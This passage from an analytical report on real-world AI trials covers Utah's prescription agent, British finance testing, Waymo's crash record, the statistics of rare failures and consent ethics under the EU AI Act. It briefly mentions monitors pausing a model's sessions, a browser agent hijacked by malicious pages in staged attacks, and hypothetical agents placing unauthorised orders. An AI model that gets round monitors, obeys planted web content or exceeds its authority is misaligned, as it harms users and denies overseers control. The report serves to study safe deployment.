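A list of permitted drugs limits a trial much as a geofence limits where a self-driving car can drive, but a patient's health can change, as the weather can inside the geofence. A drug can stay on the list while the person taking it develops kidney disease or becomes pregnant. Pharmacy records may not show these changes. The patient's full medical record often would, along with recent laboratory results and any decision to stop the drug.

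In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring access to that record for every renewal, unless the patient accepted a free video appointment. It chose a softer rule, under which Doctronic would have to recommend either record access or the appointment on a patient's first or second visit, and document the reason if the patient declined both.

The office mainly argued that a strict rule might exclude many of the people the trial is supposed to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also argued that pharmacists and online clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that Doctronic shouldn't face a higher standard. The memo concedes, however, that a pharmacist may know the customer and can talk to them face to face, and that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which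 is the subject of the trial.

It is harder to accept the office's argument that the drug list had already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memo proposed requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that reduce clotting, and a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal for patients taking the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. If those tests matter, the list had not removed every drug for which the missing record was a problem.

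The memo also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list and no longer letting the agent renew short courses of steroids by itself. Patients taking the clotting drugs would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. According to the state's slides, one drug has since come off the list and the rules for certain others are clearer.

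The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal cost $4, according to Dinsmore, so the cap would have been $200 for most patients. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals made in the trial. The slides list updated terms among the improvements.

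About seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first phase. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026, but the state could extend it once, by up to 12 months. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 proposals for other trials. The Utah Legislature requires the AI office to report the findings of such trials each year before 30 November.

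### Live testing in British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, runs a broader scheme called AI Live Testing. Firms use their AI systems in real markets while FCA staff and a technical partner, the London company Advai, advise them on managing risks and monitoring the results. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025), the scheme aims to make firms confident enough to deploy AI and to teach the regulator about its risks.

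The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and part of Lloyds Banking Group. These firms began testing in April. Their projects include investment support, credit score information, checks for money laundering and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent makes payments on someone's behalf. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

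A bank can enforce a spending limit and a list of approved recipients without relying on the agent, but these restrictions don't prevent every wrong payment. An agent could pay the same electricity bill twice without violating either restriction. If the customer's rent is due the next day, a refund a week later may come too late. A useful evaluation would therefore count wrong payments per thousand, including small ones to permitted recipients, and record how long customers waited for refunds.

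The FCA has said it will rely on its existing rules rather than add new ones for AI. Firms in the British scheme get help with deployment and presumably remain bound by the rules that already protect their customers. The European Union, by contrast, has written rules for real-world testing into its AI Act, and Utah had to waive parts of its law before Doctronic could start.

### Who can stop a trial and what widens it

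| Trial | Who can stop it | What evidence supports widening it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI; the monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume it | Replay of earlier failures with new safeguards, then close monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's browser agent | Anthropic; users can stop their own agent | Mainly staged attacks | Anthropic |
| Utah's prescription agent | The state or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason | Physicians' agreement with the agent, reported incidents and an independent review | The state, with advice from the medical board |
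| AI Live Testing | The firm; the FCA can use its general powers over firms it regulates | The FCA's announcements set no common threshold | The firm, with the FCA's support |

OpenAI paused its trial even though its staff lost the use of a very capable model, so a developer can evidently be willing to stop its own trial. But OpenAI chose the tasks for the replay, rated the failures and decided that the results were good enough. Waymo could not make such decisions for itself when California barred its cars from the freeways.

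In one respect, Utah has more power to stop a trial than California's DMV. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic without giving a reason, and the company loses its protection from the state's licensing rules as soon as it receives notice. The DMV can restrict a deployment permit without notice only if there is an imminent hazard.

The rules for widening the Utah trial are much looser. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as the share of renewals the agent approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. California, by contrast, requires 50,000 test miles before a light vehicle can move to the next stage. So far Utah has used its discretion cautiously, keeping every renewal under review for at least seven months despite encouraging figures. But it could also move on too early, and the medical board would have no agreed threshold to cite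 if it objected.

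## How much trial use is enough

Whether California's 50,000 test miles or Utah's first 250 supervised cases are enough depends on how rare a failure the trial has to rule out.

### A trial without failures

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, and what happens on one task has no effect on the next. The probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough tasks that an agent with that rate would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

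(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p, a tester needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) tasks without a failure. The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 tasks without one.

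The 95% confidence level means only that an agent with failure rate p would complete a trial of this length without a failure at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the agent is safe.

The best-known use of the formula is for cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table compares this distance with the trials in California and Utah and a hypothetical target for an agent.

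| Trial, assuming no failures | Size | Failure rate it can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, one class of drugs | 250 renewals | 1 in 84 renewals (1.2%) |
| California, one stage, light vehicle | 50,000 miles | 1 in 16,700 miles |
| California, one stage, heavy vehicle | 500,000 miles | 1 in 167,000 miles |
| Agent with a strict target | 300,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| RAND's fatality calculation | 275 million miles | 1 in 92 million miles |

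California's 50,000-mile requirement is defensible only as a minimum, because driving that far can reveal a very unsafe car but not a moderately unsafe one. Kalra and Paddock give a reported crash rate for human drivers of 190 per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. In the first stage, a test driver also prevents crashes, so a crash-free record is evidence about the car and driver together.

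Even if Utah found no serious errors in 250 renewals for a drug class, the true rate could still be up to 1.2% of patients. If nine drug classes each had a true error rate of 1.2%, there would be a 37% chance that at least one class passed its 250 cases without an error. Pooling all 2,250 cases lowers the upper bound to about 0.13%, but only for the overall rate across the nine classes combined.

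The online shop in the earlier examples gave its agent 340 similar tasks a month, so it would need 73 years to collect 300,000. One serious failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, and a second to about 630,000. The shop would also have to fix the length of the trial in advance. If it extended the trial after every failure until the results looked acceptable, a bad agent would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

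### Showing that one system is better than another

A company usually wants to know whether a new system is better than the old one, or than a person. This takes far more data, because the tester has to measure a difference between two small rates. If λ₀ is the known rate to beat and λ is the new system's true rate, Kalra and Paddock give the distance as

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The first number sets the confidence at 95%. The second gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance needed.

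| Claim about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths in the trial | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |
| 5% better than human drivers | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

The trial needed to show a 20% improvement would also involve about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 if humans drove the same distance, so nobody could run it as a test before release.

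Showing that an agent fails seriously in 0.8 rather than 1 per 100,000 tasks would take 12.4 million tasks, about 41 times as many as the simple bound requires. That assumes the tester already knows the old agent's failure rate. If not, each agent needs about 28 million tasks.

Large differences in the rates of common failures are much easier to show. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, the monitor's flags split 34 to 73 between them. If the two models were equally prone to the flagged behaviour and the flags were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons. But even if the monitor had flagged nothing, the 54,218 tasks could not have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 20,000.

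### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Ten years later, there is a great deal of evidence about one company's cars, nearly all of it gathered after release.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts. That works out at about three crashes, 55 fewer than the predicted 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag opened.

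The difference is so large that detecting it did not take billions of miles. A car with no serious crashes could have beaten this benchmark of 0.21 per million miles after about 14 million miles.

The benchmark is the part most open to argument. Waymo builds it in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
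2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers uses up the mileage of both.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. For crashes with any injury, it adds an allowance for the 32% that people do not report to the police. It makes no such allowance for serious injuries or airbags.

Waymo takes its own crash data from its reports to the federal regulator and counts crashes regardless of fault. Leaving out the allowance for serious injuries probably makes the comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo. But the way Waymo classifies injuries could favor it, because it relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Five such cases would cut the reduction from 95% to 86%, which would still be very large.

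The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the two methods have different weaknesses and their results agree in direction.

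The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than humans, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 35% fewer reportable crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and use different benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets it serves. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than humans', but the sample was small.

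Critics have raised other objections:

- Of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell as much as injuries did.
- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it shows how people drive on average, not how well a person can drive. Waymo says that public data do not allow a comparison with taxi drivers. Impact NYC nevertheless claimed that Waymo has more serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the claim wrong, and it is hard to square with one serious crash in every 90 million miles.
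- The comparison covers surface streets only. It therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where California stopped Waymo's cars in November 2026.
- A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo car. The 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout does not appear. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, add that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without any collision.

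It is still unclear whether Waymo reduces deaths. Its mileage almost equals Kalra and Paddock's RAND benchmark of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and even one would raise the requirement to 435 million. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it has too few miles for a significant result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a fatal crash in Dallas that August in which another car struck the man first. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a crash like this would count. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. He assumed about 50,000 paid rides a week, and Waymo has since grown far beyond that, but he was right that nobody could yet claim to know the effect on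 deaths.

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had driven about 65,000 driverless miles there. Even if there had been no failures, that distance would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 22,000 miles. Waymo therefore had to base its decision to launch on supervised driving, simulation and engineering judgement. The statistical proof came later, from driving with passengers and among other road users.

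### Where the formula breaks down for agents

Agents can build up experience much faster than cars. A service that handles a million tasks a day passes 300,000 tasks in about seven hours. But the formula also assumes that the system and its work stay the same, that failures are independent, and that someone notices each failure.

A new version restarts the count unless there is a reason to carry over the old evidence. If the shop's agent changed every two months, each version would complete about 680 tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 227. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools could also restart the count.

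Waymo pools the miles driven by its software releases, arguing that splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose one release drove 20 million of the 271 million miles and had serious crashes at five times the average rate. It would be expected to have about one such crash instead of 0.2, a difference too small to distinguish from bad luck.

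Copies of one agent also share their faults. In a trial with 300 customers, each running 1,000 tasks, a flaw that depends on how a customer's database is set up may spoil all of that customer's tasks or none. The trial then has 300 independent observations instead of 300,000, and a result with no failures rules out such a flaw only if it affects at least 1% of customers.

The work also changes, because people who find an agent reliable give it harder jobs, so the tasks in month six may not resemble those in the trial. Attackers can change the work more abruptly because they choose the inputs. Suppose a malicious page succeeds 1% of the time, the rate Anthropic reported for its browser agent in staged attacks. If one task in 100,000 meets such a page, attacks cause one failure in ten million tasks, and a trial of 300,000 tasks would almost certainly miss them. If malicious pages later appear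 in one task in 100, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, ten times the limit the trial seemed to establish. Testers therefore have to measure resistance to attack separately and then consider how many attacks to expect.

Some failures also go unnoticed, at least until the trial is over. If testers detect only a share d of them, the number of tasks needed rises to 3/(p × d). The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If failures were detected only at that rate, the strict target would take 2.2 million tasks. A wrong prescription may cause harm over months, so a five-month trial can miss it even if every physician pays attention.

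Finally, a failure rate doesn't measure how much each failure costs. Suppose an agent makes a $100 mistake once in 1,000 tasks and destroys $10 million worth of records once in a million. The small mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per task, and the rare disaster costs an average of $10. There is a 74% chance that the disaster won't happen in a trial of 300,000 tasks, and the shop would then underestimate its average loss by a factor of about 100.

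### Rates too low to test

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1993 two papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems require. The standard example is aircraft software whose failure would be catastrophic and should occur less than once in a billion hours. By the formula, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one test system or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

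Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record alone gives little assurance about the future. If a tester begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about 50%. A system that has run for a year without failure, for example, has roughly an even chance of another such year, unless there is other evidence in its favour.

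Butler and Finelli argued that building several versions of the software and having them check one another does not avoid the problem, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Testing that assumption to the required precision would take as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to using one AI model to monitor another.

An agent that handles a million tasks a day would need about eight years to pass the test for one failure in a billion tasks, and no version is likely to stay in service that long.

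### Starting with some confidence

The formula so far ignores everything the developer knew before the trial. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by having the tester state how probable each failure rate seems beforehand (the prior), then update those probabilities with the results. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when a trial has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the tester made up.

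*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference with only two main inputs from the tester: an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the required limit p, and the confidence θ, before the trial, that the system meets that goal. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits those inputs. In a trial without failures, this means assuming that a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one only just misses the required limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

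Suppose the limit for an agent is one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, the goal is one in ten million, and the developer is 90% confident of having met the goal. Imagine 1,000 such agents, of which 900 meet the goal and 100 are just over the limit. After 75,000 tasks, about 893 of the good agents and 47 of the bad ones would still have a clean record. Of the 940 agents left, 95% are good. The general formula is

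n = ln( C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ) / (p − ε)

The table applies it to the agent and to Zhao and colleagues' example of a car. The car has to match human drivers' fatality rate, and its developers aim to make it 100 times better than that.

| Confidence before the trial | Miles without a death | Tasks without a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
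| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| Simple formula, no prior | 275 million | 300,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the trial to a quarter of its length, and weak confidence makes it longer than the simple formula does. A developer who claims 90% confidence therefore has to justify it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety systems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by established methods. The closest equivalent for an agent is a limit it can't override, such as a payment provider's cap on refunds. With such a cap, a developer could justify high confidence that no single refund will exceed $200. It is much harder to justify 90% confidence that the agent will never send a customer's address to the wrong person, since that depends on the model's judgement.

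The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many tasks are completed without failure. A single failure greatly increases the testing needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, one death raises the distance needed to 3.88 billion miles, more than three times what an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a flat prior requires. A later paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), drops the requirement that tests be independent, which matters for copies of an agent that fail together. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

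### What a new version inherits

Zhao and colleagues also work out how much of an old version's record can count toward a new one. Suppose the old car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the target. How many more miles the new version must drive depends on how confident the developer is that it is no worse than the old one. The last column applies the same formula to an agent whose old version completed 75,000 clean tasks.

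| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 21,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 193,000 |

Even if the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than a quarter as much testing as the original trial. At 80% confidence, it needs more testing than the old version did. This is because the developer began the original trial with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but now assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. If the developer can justify the original 90% for the new version directly, it is better to start again with a trial of 75,000 tasks.

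A good track record is a poor way to justify 99% confidence that an update won't reduce safety. By the simple formula, a developer would need 299 updates in a row without a decline in safety to show that fewer than 1% of updates cause one. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks with GPT-5.5 showed that declines do happen.

Replaying the same tasks with both versions gives more direct evidence. It can show whether common faults have become rarer, but it can't show this for faults too rare for the test to detect. Old failures are also useful tests, because a new version that repeats one is no better in that respect. Neither kind of test gives much evidence about a new ability that the old version lacked.

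Evidence about a model's surroundings carries over best to the next model. If the refund cap, the permissions and the backups stay the same, tests of them remain valid. But Zhao and colleagues caution that when the learned part of a system changes, so does the set of failures its safety systems have to catch. OpenAI found this with the barriers around its long-running model.

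## Risk to people who did not agree to the test

No trial before release can rule out every rare failure, so somebody has to bear the remaining risk. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who sign a consent form first, people who walk past a test car or receive an agent's email usually have not agreed to take that risk.

The ethical objection to such tests has three premises:

1. Some failures appear only in real use.
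2. Real use puts people at risk who have not agreed to the test.
3. Nobody may put people at risk in a test without their consent or an adequate substitute for it.

If all three premises are true, a developer needs more than its own customers' agreement before it starts a field trial. The first premise has good support, including the lane lines that confused a car at sunset and the new failures of OpenAI's long-running model. The second can hold even when a company tests only on its own staff, since that model posted its work to a public contest and strangers built on it. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

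### A pedestrian, a supplier and a pharmacist

A test car can kill a pedestrian, as one did in Tempe, and pedestrians cannot opt out of crossing the street. But they don't consent to human drivers either, including learners. If the car and its test driver together are no more dangerous than ordinary traffic, the test adds no risk and there is little to consent to, but the developer doesn't yet know whether that is true. A test car that crashed twice as often as people do would cause about 0.1 extra reported crashes over California's 50,000 miles. A city might reasonably accept that risk, but the developer should not make that decision for it.

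The supplier's case is different because the shop can easily ask a supplier for consent. Suppose the online shop lets a new agent negotiate the price of cardboard boxes, and the supplier's sales clerk thinks she is writing to an employee. Suppliers already risk dealing with incompetent buyers, so a hard bargain doesn't wrong her in a new way. The trial adds a risk if the agent could order 50,000 boxes without authority, because the supplier might buy the cardboard to make them.

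The shop may prefer not to tell the clerk that she is dealing with an AI agent, because she might then negotiate differently. Researchers who pose as customers have the same problem. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers*, an article on research oversight, cites British guidelines under which staff who unknowingly deal with a "mystery shopper" must not be left worse off. By that standard, the shop could avoid telling the clerk only if it honoured every order the agent placed.

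In a trial like Utah's, a patient can accept a risk to their own health but not on behalf of the pharmacist, who may be blamed for dispensing a drug the patient should have stopped taking. The pharmacist's power to send a renewal back offers protection, but each refusal leaves a patient waiting for medicine.

It is not settled what medical researchers owe to bystanders. US federal research rules require researchers to minimise risks to their subjects but do not mention third parties, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this difference in treatment is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

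The problem is especially clear in studies that deliberately infect volunteers, who could then infect their neighbours. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes several responses. Researchers can seek the neighbours' consent, isolate the volunteers until the risk to others is close to zero, or monitor the area for infections. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of isolation is a firm limit on its permissions. If the shop's agent can't place an order without an employee's signature, the supplier faces much less risk that would require its consent.

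### The cost of waiting

The main argument against caution is that delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths among people who never agreed to the delay. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled American road deaths under different introduction dates for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

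This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection or letting any one person veto a technology, but a weaker argument for testing without consent.

The results depend on assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. RAND states that the model works out the consequences of whatever the user assumes about these rates and does not predict them. The early scenario also starts with a car that is already safer than the average driver, but a developer running a first road test does not know whether its car meets that condition.

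A regulator also could not easily check that a car had reached the 10% threshold. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study with Paddock, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show a 10% reduction in deaths, roughly 190 times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also thought the right moment to deploy the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the self-driving company Nuro and stated that he had no influence on the work.

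In another reply, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a critic points out that a drug company can't escape the rules for trials by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, does allow doctors to try an unproven treatment when no effective one exists. But that patient takes the risk in the hope of benefiting, whereas a pedestrian bears a risk for the sake of future road users.

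The harm from a delay also depends on its length and on what is delayed. RAND's late scenario involves a wait of 20 years, while a regulator might need a few months to review a test plan. Some patients in Utah may go without medicine while they wait for an appointment, so delaying a good prescription agent could harm them. If the shop's purchasing agent arrives six months late, the shop pays slightly more for boxes.

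### An ethics for experimental technology

If developers cannot ask everyone for consent but would be wrong to ask nobody, they need another standard. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes one for technologies with little operating experience behind them. It gives three reasons why individual consent fails in such cases. First, it can be very hard to identify everyone who might be affected. Second, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block the technology, however large its benefit to society. Third, the information people would need may not exist yet, because some of the risks are unknown.

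He therefore returns to the principles from which medical ethics derives consent and rewrites them as 16 conditions:

| Principle | Conditions for the experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Somebody monitors the risks while respecting privacy. The people in charge are able and willing to change or stop it. They contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked in, and do not undermine resilience. |
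| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation. |

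Van de Poel intends each condition to hold unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, so two people could agree on all 16 and still disagree about a particular trial. The condition on withdrawal also brings back part of the problem he set out to avoid. A pedestrian can withdraw from a road test only by staying off the street or by getting the car off it, and the second option would let one person veto the test.

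London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, propose an institution instead of a list. They want a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration to admit self-driving cars in stages:

1. In early-phase testing, the developer uses simulation and controlled sites to find out where the system works and where it fails.
2. In transitional testing, the system enters real traffic under close monitoring, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones.
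3. In confirmatory testing, trained engineers supervise it in uncontrolled conditions for long enough to measure its reliability. They log every intervention and trace its cause.
4. After approval, which covers only the conditions in which the system has met its benchmarks, the regulator keeps collecting data and can require changes.

The regulator would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. A change to any part would require a new evaluation. This is stricter than California's rules, which do not list new driving software among the changes that need approval. Approving ensembles would suit agents well, because a model that is harmless with one set of tools can be dangerous with another. It would also be expensive, because developers often change models, tools and instructions.

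London and Danks concede that their scheme still tests cars on members of the public who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, never consented. They answer that some learning in real traffic is unavoidable, and that the regulator in their scheme could at least halt an experiment on the public's behalf. How well this protects the public depends on the regulator's information. After the Cruise crash of October 2023, California took three weeks to suspend the company's driverless permits.

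### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned several of these ideas into law. Article 60 of its AI Act covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real conditions outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes that authorities run. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a developer may run such a test only if it meets conditions that include these:

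- **Plan.** The developer gives the national authority a plan covering the aims, methods, places, people, dates and monitoring.
- **Approval.** The authority approves the test and the plan. If it has not answered within 30 days, the law treats both as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval.
- **Registration.** The developer registers the test in an EU database. Tests for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.
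- **Consent.** The subjects give informed consent. Police tests are exempt if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects.
- **Time limit.** The test lasts no more than six months. The developer can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.
- **Oversight.** Qualified people with the necessary training and authority supervise the test.
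- **Reversal.** People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and may ask the developer to delete their data. Authorities can carry out unannounced inspections. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so.

Article 61 sets out what subjects must know before they agree to a test. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists the test's nature, aims, conditions and duration, any "possible inconvenience", the right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. "Inconvenience" is too mild a word for a test that could lead to someone losing a job. The list does not explicitly mention risk of harm, though an honest description of the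 test's nature would have to include it.

Approval by silence is the weakest safeguard, because an overworked authority can let a dangerous plan through without reading it. In that case, nobody with democratic legitimacy has judged the risk.

### Which rules apply now, and to which agents

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened Article 60 in July 2026 to also cover AI in products such as medical devices, which would probably include a prescription agent like Utah's. The article had covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes.

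The same regulation added Article 60a for products with their own safety rules, such as cars, aircraft and machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests of these products. If it does, it must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60a carries over the rules on consent, oversight, withdrawal, liability and the time limit, but leaves out the requirement that people can reverse the system's outputs.

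That omission makes sense, because nobody can reverse a collision. It is harder to explain why the consent rule was kept. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. This presumably includes passengers but not pedestrians, because road tests would be impossible if everyone near a test car had to consent.

Articles 60, 60a and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their main duties will apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, it is debatable how far Article 60 binds anyone. A company can also launch a hiring system now without meeting those duties, which will apply to it later only if its design changes significantly or a public authority is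 meant to use it. A developer therefore now has a reason to skip the test and go straight to market.

These articles don't cover most general-purpose agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as the developer states it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent that its developer advertises for screening job applicants is probably a hiring system, but an agent for general office work doesn't become one just because it can read a CV. The 2026 regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The shop's purchasing agent is not high-risk, so Article 61 doesn't protect the supplier.

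If a developer builds a high-risk agent on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises the agent instead of a national authority, with exceptions such as medical devices. The AI Office would then probably decide whether to approve the test.

### A hiring agent on trial

Suppose a developer wants to test a hiring agent at a large European company for four months. The agent reads applications, writes to referees, arranges interviews and rejects weak candidates. Each of the 2,000 applicants names two referees.

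| Condition | How the developer could meet it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and approval | The plan gives the number of applicants, the dates and the monitoring | The agent may contact people whom the plan does not mention |
| Consent | Applicants sign before the agent opens their files | Someone who badly needs the job may not feel free to refuse |
| Time limit | Four months is within the limit | A bad choice may come to light only after a year in the job |
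| Oversight | Trained recruiters check every rejection | After the first few hundred, they may stop reading closely |
| Reversal | Recruiters can reopen a rejected application | Somebody else may already have the job |
| Withdrawal | The developer deletes the applicant's data | Referees still have the emails that the agent sent them |

There are twice as many referees as applicants. A referee who answers the agent's questions arguably participates in the test, in which case the developer needs 4,000 more signed and dated consents before the agent emails anyone. If referees are not subjects of the test, they have no rights under Article 61. The agent's mistakes can also hurt applicants who refuse to take part. A recruiter handles their files, but they compete for the same jobs as people the agent has assessed.

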